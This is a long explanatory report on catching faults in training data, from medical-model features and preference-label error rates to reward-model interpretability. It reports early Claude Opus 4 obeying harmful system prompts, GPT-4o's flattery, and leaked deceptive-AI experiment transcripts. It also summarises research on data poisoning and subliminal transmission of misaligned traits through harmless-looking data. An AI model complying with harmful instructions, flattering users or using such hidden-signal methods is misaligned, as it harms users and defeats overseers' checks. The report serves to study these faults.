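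Sutariya and Petersen tested a cruder kind of deletion, blacking out everything in chest X-rays except the lungs and a margin around them to remove signals unrelated to disease. The diagnostic AUC hardly changed on images from the hospital that supplied the training data (0.764 before, 0.759 after), but it fell from 0.742 to 0.696 on images from another hospital. A team that tested only on its own images would have missed most of this drop. Cropping the images to a rectangle around the lungs, which avoids artificial edges, kept the outside AUC at 0.738. Both methods made it harder to recover patients' race from the model's internal representation of the outside images.

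So a veto should normally open an investigation. In the first example, about six investigations would uncover one corrupted feature, which makes them worthwhile if finding a fault is worth more than six times the cost of checking a veto. For a model that will guide treatment, it usually will be. The investigation could start with the cheapest checks:

1. Look at the effect in another display and in another model of similar accuracy. If it disappears, the display may be at fault, though the smooth oxygen-ratio curve shows that a model can also hide a real error.
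2. Trace some of the values back to their source. Find out who recorded them, when, and what the software does with missing entries.
3. Test whether the effect holds in later records or at another hospital.
4. Look for independent evidence that the effect is real, such as direct measurements of the patients.

What to do next depends on the cause. If the records are wrong, the team should correct them and retrain the model, and the feature may then be useful. If the display is misleading, the team should replace it and keep the model. A surprising effect that survives these checks can stay in the model. If a pattern is real but local, the team may need to change the training data or limit where the model is used. For instance, Lang and colleagues found that the exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether a model classified it as abnormal, perhaps because staff use portable machines for sicker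 patients. They suggested that developers could train separate models for portable and standard X-rays.

Deleting a feature is right when its information won't be available at prediction time. The test score may fall, but the lost accuracy was never available in practice. Deletion can also be a sensible temporary measure when a model is already in use and a suspicious feature could cause serious harm. But the team should test the reduced model before relying on it and keep looking for the cause.

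### What other checks can catch

Expert review is one of several ways to look for data faults. The comparison below is based on how each check works, not on a side-by-side trial.

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert veto | Features with an implausible meaning, timing or direction | Faults that weaken an effect or match the expert's expectations, and faults in the test |
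| Automatic data validation | Impossible values, changed formats, missing batches | Wrong values that look normal |
| Reporting checklists | Mistakes in how developers split, prepared and tested the data | Faults the developers don't know about |
| Later or outside data | Patterns tied to one place or period | Faults that the new data share |

Automatic data validation compares incoming data with fixed rules or with earlier batches. It can flag a body temperature of 10°F, a number that arrives as text, or a sudden drop in the number of records. It would probably have accepted the miscoded coma scores, because the lowest score is valid. But it can check every record each night, which no clinician will do.

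Checklists are better suited to leakage that doesn't show in the features. Kapoor and Narayanan proposed model info sheets, in which researchers explain why their model is free of each type of leakage. They later helped write REFORMS, a broader 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. Its model had leakage between training and test data, which a music producer could not have seen in a list of features. A checklist might have prompted the researchers or a reviewer to ask about it. The same article calls a checklist "far from enough" by itself, and developers can fill one in wrongly.

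Testing a model on outside data can expose a pattern that nobody thought to question, or support an effect that an expert finds implausible, as it did when models predicted patients' race from X-rays. But a pattern that holds up in outside data isn't necessarily legitimate. A model that predicts intensive care admission from mechanical ventilation could do equally well at another hospital, because ventilation usually follows admission there too. A doctor would spot that leak from the feature's name.

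A fall in accuracy on outside data doesn't identify the cause either. The patients may differ, or staff may record the same measurement in another way. Expert review and outside testing work well together because the test shows that something has changed and the experts may be able to identify what it was.

### How to ask for better judgements

The apartment-price experiments gave one reason for reviewers to write down their expectations before they see what the model does. Chi and colleagues add that judging a model's reasons afterwards invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In their study, two physicians rated each visit, and two of the researchers made the final decision when the ratings differed by more than one point. It would be better for someone with no stake in the model to make such decisions.

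HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that research published in August 2026 suggests reducing overreliance by asking users for an initial hypothesis before they see the AI's output. That study concerned diagnosis, so it is only indirect evidence about auditing features.

Some objections require knowledge that a clinician may not have. UC Davis Health's *Why human review is key to the success of AI* (2026) describes a panel with experts in medicine, epidemiology, behavioural science, engineering and data science. Courtney Lyles, who led this study and worked on the eye-photograph study, recommends adding patient advocates and community members. The panel can ask whether a pattern comes from differences in the dataset, the way patients interact with a medical device, or a social rather than medical cause. These questions could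 help with cases like the eyeliner, where knowing who wears make-up matters more than knowing about blood. Lang and colleagues say that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed some of their findings, but they did not test this with a separate panel.

Panel members should record their answers separately before any discussion, so that one confident person doesn't sway the rest. The team must also decide how many objections count as a veto. Suppose two experts each reject half of the corrupted features and 5% of the sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. In the example with 100 features, if both must object, 67% of vetoes are right, but the chance of catching at least one corrupted feature falls to 44%. If one objection is enough, that chance rises to 94%, but only 14% of vetoes are right. Two doctors with the same training often make the same mistakes, so a second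 doctor may add less than in this example.

For an audit, it makes sense to accept all objections and then sort them by strength. Reviewers could state on the form whether an effect is merely surprising or impossible, how sure they are, and what would explain it. An objection like "patients can't have this test before admission" gives an investigator something specific to check, unlike "this looks odd".

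The team should also record what each investigation finds. If 10 of the first 60 vetoes lead to a confirmed fault, about 17% of that team's vetoes are right, and it can use that rate to plan its next review.

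## How many of the preference labels used to train language models are wrong?

A *preference label* records which of two answers a person judged better. Developers use these labels to train a *reward model*, which scores answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. A team that doubts a value in a hospital record can often trace it to its source, but preference labels are harder to check because most of them record someone's opinion.

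Nobody knows how many preference labels are wrong. For one widely used dataset, published figures range from under 1% to 39%, mainly because researchers counted different things as errors.

### How flipped labels change a reward model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

chance that answer A is preferred to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

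Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B. The fitted reward gap between them is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If one label in five flips at random, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. A still has the higher reward, but the gap falls to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05, which is about half as large. Random errors flatten the curves of a medical model in the same way. Most pairs have only one label, so in practice a reward model has to learn these rates by pooling similar pairs.

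*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations with two candidate replies. Wu swapped varying shares of the labels at random and trained reward models on the resulting data. For a small model, the average gap between the two replies' scores halved when 16% of the labels were swapped. For a model about 23 times larger, it halved at 33%. By the formula, the gap for a pair that 90% of people agree on should halve at about 19%.

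Developers could easily miss this damage. They usually check a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs where it scores the preferred answer higher. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. With half the labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, the picks were no better than random. Yet the scores that reward model gave its picks kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, which would look like improvement.

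Errors on close calls did the most harm. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the small reward model reversed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% for swapping the 30% with the largest gaps. Real mistakes are probably concentrated on close calls, so tests that swap pairs at random may understate their effect.

### Why the audits disagree

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels in HH-RLHF that clash with the labels on similar conversations. They went through its 8,552 test pairs as follows:

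1. Find the 15 conversations with the most similar prompts.
2. Have a language model estimate how likely the recorded choice is, first without help and then after reading each similar conversation and its label.
3. Flag the pairs for which these examples shift the estimate unusually far up or down, compared with neighbouring pairs. This gave 450 pairs.
4. Put each flagged pair next to the similar pair that lowered the estimate most, and ask a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether either label is clearly the wrong way round. Its instructions were to let toss-ups pass.

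Gemini confirmed 191 wrong labels. Some of them belonged to the similar pairs, so fewer than 191 of the 450 flagged labels were confirmed wrong. In one case, a person who had been drinking asked whether they could drive. The label favoured a reply that suggested trying it out over one that recommended a bus or an Uber.

Song and colleagues then gave the same pairs to two other AI models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on 38. The models differed mainly in how bad a label had to be before they marked it wrong.

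The 191 errors are 2.2% of the test set, which is a minimum because the audit examined only the most suspicious pairs and their neighbours. When Song and colleagues chose pairs at random instead, Gemini flagged 18.4% of the test pairs and 14.9% of the training pairs as errors, but no person rechecked those labels. At the 18.4% rate, Gemini would flag nearly 1,600 pairs in the whole test set.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher figures for some datasets. It used Cleanlab, software that applies confident learning, the method behind the best-known audit of image labels. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection based on votes for Reddit comments, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, in which people rated single answers for helpfulness. The flagged labels are those to which a model trained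 on the same data gave a low probability, and neither a person nor an AI judge read the answers to check them.

The gap between these datasets may reflect the kind of label more than its quality. Pan and colleagues list 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that they entered each answer separately, as good or bad. But the original raters only chose the better of two answers, so a good answer counts as bad if the other answer was better. Software that checks one answer at a time would flag many such labels even if every comparison was right. HelpSteer's ratings describe single answers, so they don't have this problem.

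Confident learning also relies on errors being rare, as Larson and Leach point out, so a result of 39% or 48% is a reason to doubt the method. If a model couldn't tell good answers from bad ones at all, its guesses would disagree with about half the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP.

| Audit | Share of labels | What counted as an error | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, HH-RLHF test set | 2.2% (191 labels) | A choice that is clearly worse than the alternative | One AI model |
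| The same pairs, stricter rules | 1.4% (118) or 0.4% (38) | The same | At least two, or all three, AI models |
| Song and colleagues, random HH-RLHF pairs | 15% to 18% | The same | One AI model |
| Pan and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 39% | A label that a trained model finds unlikely | Nobody |
| Pan and colleagues, SHP | 48% | The same | Nobody |
| Pan and colleagues, HelpSteer | 3.6% | The same | Nobody |

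The 15% to 18% figure is probably the most useful of these, because it comes from a random sample and a judge that read the answers. It still depends on a single AI model, and the most lenient of the three judges would have given a lower figure. On the flagged pairs, Gemini found a contradiction in 38% and Claude in 25%.

A method can be good at finding wrong labels without giving an overall error rate. Land used the answers of 114 models to rank the items in seven benchmarks by how suspicious their labels looked. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. The ranking is very useful for fixing a benchmark, but it doesn't show how many of the lower-ranked items are mislabelled.

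The clearest case of corrupted preference data was in UltraFeedback, another popular dataset, where a pipeline bug distorted some of the scores given by language models. According to Wu, correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found it by inspecting the data by hand, months after the release.

### Slips, disagreements and unstable preferences

Anthropic's researchers agreed with HH-RLHF's annotators 63% of the time about which of two responses was better. If every pair had one right answer, and researchers and annotators made independent mistakes equally often, each group would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. But we'd also expect 63% agreement if nobody made mistakes and opinion on every pair was split three to one.

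A preference label can look wrong for three reasons. The rater may have misread an answer or clicked the wrong button, in which case it makes sense to correct the label. Two careful raters may want different things from an answer, and then both their labels are accurate. Or the rater may have no settled view, so the label depends on the wording or the moment, and there may be no correct label to restore.

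Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for instability by comparing ratings that the same person gave to the same or very similar material. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, 20% of such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 36% did. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two similar requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

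The researchers sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had rated an identical exchange inconsistently:

| Likely reason | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | The reply to "Hello" |
| An opinion formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| A problem with the task, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question, rated 47 and 1 |
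| A real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply about people who lead an insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

Only four of these look like slips. But the sample is small, and the sorting depended on the researchers' judgment of which exchanges people could have an opinion about. Both datasets also use ratings, and a person whose ratings drift by 20 points might still choose the same answer in a direct comparison.

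In PluriHarms, inconsistent raters also rated requests about 13 points less harmful on average than consistent raters did. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model. A consistent rater can also be wrong, for example by misunderstanding the instructions the same way every time.

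Asking raters to confirm their choices may not reveal mistakes. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report the switch 91% of the time. One had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate. The page didn't show the two answers side by side, so this was partly a test of memory. Some people may also have noticed the switch without saying so. Still, if a bug reversed the labels, annotators might well approve them.

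### When the rater's state might shift the labels

Random flips pull every reward gap towards zero, but an influence shared by many raters can raise or lower the rewards for a whole class of answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort. They propose a way to test this but report no data. Most of the evidence that this kind of work is stressful comes from content moderation, where people read violent and abusive material all day. Much less is known about the people who compare chatbot answers.

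Even a modest effect could matter. Suppose people are evenly split between a comforting answer and a practical one, and stress raises support for the comforting answer to 65%. If stressed raters supply a fifth of the labels, the comforting answer would be preferred in 53% of comparisons, and the reward gap between the two answers would go from 0 to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would make the estimate of that gap more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

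A reward gap of 0.12 is small, but the next stage of training can magnify its effect. In that stage, developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, an extra reward of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose to start by measuring comforting language in three successive versions of one open model. They acknowledge that this could show that their measures work, but not that stressed raters caused any difference. Researchers would need the raters' own records or a controlled experiment to show the cause.

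### What happened when researchers corrected the labels

Song and colleagues also applied their audit to HH-RLHF's training set, where Gemini identified 3,873 wrong labels. They then compared several versions of the data using DPO, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Reversing or deleting the wrong labels raised accuracy on the corrected test set from 69.2% to 69.8%. On 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, the best version scored 72.5% and the uncorrected data 69.0%, a difference of five pairs. When they repeated the comparison with five runs per version, starting from a partly trained model, correction raised accuracy by 3.6 points on the reversed pairs but by only 0.15 points on the whole test set.

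The gains were small partly because the model had mostly not learned the wrong labels. Late in training on the uncorrected data, it matched 71% of a sample of clean labels but only 41% of those that Gemini had flagged as wrong. Correct labels on similar conversations had apparently outweighed the wrong ones. The corrections also affected only 2.4% of the training pairs, so if the true error rate is 15%, most of the errors remained.

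Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, found larger benefits with a much bigger and messier collection. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People checked some of the labels, and AI models used those examples as a guide to check more. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve the reward model, while adding checked pairs improved it steadily.

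They also reversed labels from the 14 million discarded pairs and reused them, which raised the reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. If most of the original labels had been right, reversing them should have made the model worse, so many of them were probably backwards. This doesn't give an error rate for preference data in general, because the team had singled out those pairs as suspect.

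The quality of the checking made a large difference. Starting from a model that scored 71.0, Liu and colleagues tried three ways of having people check labels:

| What the human checkers had | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also detailed rules, search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Each method used a different batch of data, and the batches alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the difference in data may explain the whole of the first gain. In a separate comparison, checking by AI models without human examples added only 0.1 points. A second check therefore adds little if the checker has no more information than the first rater.

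Reversing labels is also riskier than deleting pairs, because reversing a correct label adds an error to the data, while deleting the pair only loses one example. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. The best method deleted a pair when most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. Reversing those labels instead gave worse results than no cleaning on three of the four datasets, and reversing labels based on a single AI judge's verdicts gave worse results on all four. Reversal may have worked for Liu and colleagues because they used examples checked by people to guide which labels they reversed.

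These experiments are all weakened by the lack of an independent record of which answer was better. Yeh and Li scored the final models with another reward model, which may favor the same answers as the six that did the cleaning. Song and colleagues used Gemini to correct both the training labels and the test labels. A higher score on such a test shows that a model more closely matches the judge, but it may not be closer to what people want.

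### Is a preference for long or confident answers an error?

The miscoded coma scores in the intensive care data were wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, because staff had never been able to test those patients. A preference label records the rater's judgement, so there is no similar fact to check it against. If a rater sincerely likes long answers, a label favouring a longer but worse answer is accurate about what the rater likes and wrong about which answer is better. By the test this report has used for medical data, that label is an error if it is meant to record which answer is better. If it is meant to record what the rater likes, the label is correct and the objective is badly chosen.

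One way to tell whether a label is wrong is to ask whether the rater would change it after learning more. Song and colleagues also audited HelpSteer2, in which people rate single answers from 0 to 4. A student had asked for articles about systems for reporting road problems. One answer confidently listed several articles that the researchers could not verify, and a rater gave it the top score. Another rater gave 1 to a similar answer full of unverifiable statistics. The first rater would presumably lower the score after searching for the articles, so it is reasonable to call it an error. Someone who reads two correct answers carefully and still prefers the longer one has not made this kind of error. If developers want short answers, they need to ask raters a different question.

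Many cases fall in between. A rater may choose a long answer because it looks thorough, without reading all of it, and not know afterwards why they chose it. Raters may also favour length for different reasons, so a single dataset can contain both faults.

A reward model's behaviour doesn't show how many of its labels were wrong either. Land found that reward models judge style better than facts, which could be due to raters' tastes or their failure to check the facts. Random errors can also make a reward model favour longer answers. As Wu swapped more labels at random, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.39, even though random swaps don't themselves favour long answers. A reward model that favours length may therefore have learned from raters who prefer it, raters who read carelessly, or labels scrambled by a bug.

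Written instructions would make it easier to decide which labels are wrong. A label that rewards padding is an error if raters were told to ignore length unless the extra text is useful, but not if they were asked only which answer they prefer. An auditor has to apply the same instructions the raters had, or the audit will count labels that followed those instructions as errors. The guidelines for Gemini put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful, so a rater told to pick the more helpful answer could have done exactly that and still appear among the 191.

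## Can anyone inspect what a reward model or language model relies on?

Rechecking preference labels one at a time is slow, and the checker may share the first rater's tastes. An expert with a veto would instead review what a model has learned from all the labels together. But a language model doesn't come with a list of named features, like the age and heart rate in a medical model. Its input is text, which software splits into words and parts of words and converts into long lists of unnamed numbers.

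An expert could not judge a reward model well from a list of words, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. A reward model might correctly score "stop taking the tablets" highly in one conversation and poorly in another. A doctor would want to review a feature like "advises stopping a medicine without asking why the patient takes it", but the data has no column for that. Someone therefore has to discover and name the features before an expert can object to one.

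A reward model is easier to examine than a language model in one respect. It produces a single score, so we can at least ask whether a given property of an answer raises or lowers it.

### Turning preference labels into readable features

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, produced a list of such properties automatically, using sparse autoencoders. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each item of data from a fixed stock of patterns, using only a few of them at a time. This restriction pushes each pattern towards standing for one recognisable thing, such as the use of emojis. The method has five steps:

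1. Convert each of the two answers in a pair into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtract one list from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. The researchers allowed it 32 patterns, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a pattern is strong, and ask it to describe how the two answers differ.
4. Have another model apply this description to 300 other pairs, and keep it only if the results match the pattern better than chance would explain.
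5. Estimate how much the pattern changes an answer's chance of being preferred.

The last step fits a simple formula to the labels, one pattern at a time:

log-odds that answer A is preferred = α + β × (strength of the pattern) + γ × (difference in length)

Here α is a baseline and β is the effect of the pattern. Without the length term, some patterns would merely stand in for length. The result is a short list of named features with a direction for each, which is what an expert needs for a veto. These are some of the findings from five collections of labels:

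| Source of the labels | What the answer does | Change in its chance of being preferred, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
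| Reddit votes | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

Many people would object to the first row, and their objection would have been useful. In the pairs with the strongest refusals, the researchers found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often contained unsafe material, and that users overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer. After they reversed the labels on 1,000 of these pairs and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), with no detectable loss of other abilities.

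The users had presumably clicked on the answers they liked, so the labels were accurate and this was another fault in the objective. Reversing the labels still produced a safer model.

The sustainability row is easier to misread. In the examples, sustainability seems to have been irrelevant to what the users had asked, so the raters' choices were reasonable. A reviewer might instead conclude that the raters disliked environmentalism, although 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The reviewer would still be right to worry about this feature, because a reward model trained on these choices might also penalise sustainability in conversations where it matters.

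These features don't capture everything a model can learn from the labels. Together, they predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, about two-thirds of the way from guessing to a full reward model's 0.766. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numbers that summarise an answer's meaning are unlikely to reflect whether it is true. A feature such as "recommends a dangerous dose" would probably never reach the list, even though a doctor would be very good at rejecting it.

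Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted people's choices. They rated all 47 as interpretable and 41 as helpful. In another check, a language model compared the four active features with the reasons raters had written for their choices. At least one feature matched the reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. Neither check measured whether anyone could find a fault. Nobody appears to have given feature descriptions like these to doctors, lawyers or other specialists and counted the faults they caught.

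Two teams could also give an expert different lists of features to review, just as two equally accurate medical models can have different curves. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) rebuilt the method, mainly using a different model to summarise the answers, and reports that the original features were difficult to reproduce whatever settings the researchers tried.

### Looking inside the reward model

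A description of the labels doesn't show what a particular reward model learned from them. Finding that out requires looking inside the model, but most of the available tools were built for models that write text. According to *reward-lens* (2026), these tools relate a model's internal activity to the words it might produce next. A reward model produces a score instead of words, so the reward-lens software library measures how much each part of the model raises or lowers that score.

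Other researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to the internal activity itself. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten patterns that best separated truthful from untruthful answers in one model. Four directly concerned whether a statement is correct. The descriptions range from "WRONG, untrue remarks" to "Concluding or summarizing statements". A reviewer might reasonably object that summarising is not a sign of truth, but would first have to check whether the description was accurate.

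*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) had too many patterns for people to interpret by hand, so it used GPT-4o to describe them. One pattern that raised the score was described as ethical considerations, including privacy and respect. No expert would veto a pattern with that description, but the pattern might respond to answers that only sound ethical, and a short description wouldn't show that.

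Bad data in one subject area can also affect a model's scores in others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one area reversed its preferences in seven others. A specialist in one of those seven could see that the scores were wrong but find nothing wrong in the training data from their own field.

The same study found that training on any narrow set of pairs, harmful or not, made the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers more alike. Only the harmful pairs also made the model score harmful answers favourably. A reviewer who took the increased similarity as a sign of corrupted data would therefore raise false alarms.

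### How developers noticed real faults

In the cases that developers have described in public, the first sign was usually strange output. One of the earliest is in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a paper from OpenAI. Training was supposed to make this quantity as large as possible:

reward − λ × drift

The second term is the usual penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier behaviour, and here it kept the text close to natural language. While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also changed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained to maximise −reward − λ × drift. It still wrote natural language, but it was trained towards the lowest possible reward, and the paper describes its output as "not gibberish but maximally bad".

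Anyone who read the output could tell something was wrong. Reviewing the preference labels would not have revealed the fault, because it was in the code.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025), a report on the models' testing, describes how early versions of Claude Opus 4 often obeyed harmful system prompts (instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts). When told to act as the software behind a medical advice app that sold sham products, they complied almost every time. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It doesn't think this was the only cause, and fixing the problem took several other changes to training.

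A missing dataset is hard to find by reviewing data, because every remaining example may be fine. An expert might notice that a whole topic was absent, but only if they had a good idea of what the training data should contain. Automatically comparing the planned datasets with the ones used would be more reliable.

The same system card describes the opposite mistake, which was including data that should have been left out. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a chicken company, and to instructions to protect its interests. Researchers had invented the company for an experiment on deceptive AI, and about 150,000 published transcripts from that experiment had entered the training data without the prompts that explained the fiction. Most readers would take Jones Foods for an ordinary chatbot invention, but someone who knew the experiment could recognise it at once.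 This is close to an expert veto, except that the expertise concerned an AI experiment and the evidence was the model's answers. Anthropic added training data that largely but not completely removed the habit. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 still has a section on continued hallucinations about the experiment.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained in November 2025 that ChatGPT was too familiar, and a researcher suggested also checking how often it used the words "goblin" and "gremlin". Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later found that two-thirds of the uses of the word came from the 2.5% of responses in which users had selected a "Nerdy" personality.

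Engineers then compared training outputs that contained these words with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for nerdiness tended to score the outputs that mentioned creatures higher. This is a practical way to examine a reward without looking inside the model, since anyone can suggest a feature and the developer can test whether it raises the score. Any reader would have rejected "mentions goblins" as a sign of a good answer, but nobody thought to test it until the goblins appeared. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had started training the next model, whose data also contained many mentions of goblins.

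### When internal descriptions helped

Descriptions of a model's internal activity helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigated this fault with two modified copies of the model. One copy describes the original model's internal activity in ordinary words, and the other tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.

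For one English message that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and later found data that fit this explanation.

The odd answers had already shown that something was wrong, so the descriptions helped diagnose the problem rather than detect it. The descriptions also contain many false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur, then checking the conclusion by other means.

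An implausible description may also be no evidence of a fault in the model. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers began training the describing copy with deliberately implausible statements. Its descriptions eventually allowed almost as accurate a reconstruction as those of a normally trained copy, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. An expert who rejected those statements would be finding fault with the descriptions rather than the model.

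In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026), software agents used the same kind of description to look for the cause of a deliberately planted fault. They found it in 12% to 15% of attempts, four to five times the rate for other methods.

Researchers are also trying to trace a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) trained a small language model to reply with one nonsense word when given another. In three runs, removing the responsible examples and retraining reduced this behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points. Removing the same number of other examples at random had no effect. This is strong evidence that the removed examples caused the behaviour, but the researchers already knew which ones to remove. Finding them is the hard part of a real investigation, and retraining a large model to test each suspicion would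 be very expensive.

All of the developers' faults were conspicuous enough for someone to investigate, so these cases can't show how many faults a specialist would overlook.

### Some harmful data look harmless

Reading the training data has a more basic limit, because a person may see nothing wrong with an example that changes a model's behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The data can also transmit misaligned behaviour. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that transmission occurred even after the researchers removed references to the trait.

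No specialist, whether in birds or numbers, could veto a list such as "845, 778, 982" for promoting owls, because the sequence has no meaning that a reader could object to.

It is less clear how often this matters outside experiments. Nature Asia notes that the teacher and the student were copies of the same model, that the traits were simple, and that the mechanism is still unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power because it trains a small addition to a model instead of changing all of it. If that is right, the risk may be much smaller for models trained in other ways. But the original experiment shows that data that looks meaningless to a reader can still affect a model.

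Other studies reach similar conclusions without using lists of numbers. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can appear harmless to an automatic monitor and still make a small model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that poisoned data with little effect on their own can change a model's behaviour once someone adds clean data.

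### What a specialist could notice

A specialist who reads samples of the data has a good chance of finding a common fault. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI model reads 100 to 200 examples from a set of 1,000, lists any bad patterns, and estimates how common each one is. In a set of flattering business advice, it estimated that 80% to 90% of the answers encouraged people to trust their instincts over evidence. An experienced business adviser would probably notice that within the first few examples.

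Rare faults are much easier to miss:

chance of seeing at least one bad example = 1 − (1 − share of bad examples)^(number read)

If 1% of a large dataset is bad, a specialist who reads 200 random examples has an 87% chance of seeing at least one bad example. If 0.1% is bad, the chance is 18%. The specialist must also recognise the bad example, and one odd answer among 200 is easy to dismiss as a slip.

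Samples and feature lists help catch different faults. A pharmacist who reads samples can spot a wrong dose that a list of general features would leave out. A list is better for catching a small bias spread over thousands of labels, such as a preference for confident answers, because no single example would look wrong. Neither is likely to expose a reversed sign in the training code, an omitted dataset or harmful data that look harmless. A specialist may also approve a false pattern because it matches their own beliefs, as a doctor can when checking a curve in a medical model.

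Strange answers were the first sign of trouble in all five of the developers' cases, so specialists might do better to spend some of their time questioning the trained model about their own field. They can already judge an answer about medicine or law without learning what a sparse autoencoder is. Nobody has compared this with having them review features. Reading answers also misses some problems, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which its testers did not catch.
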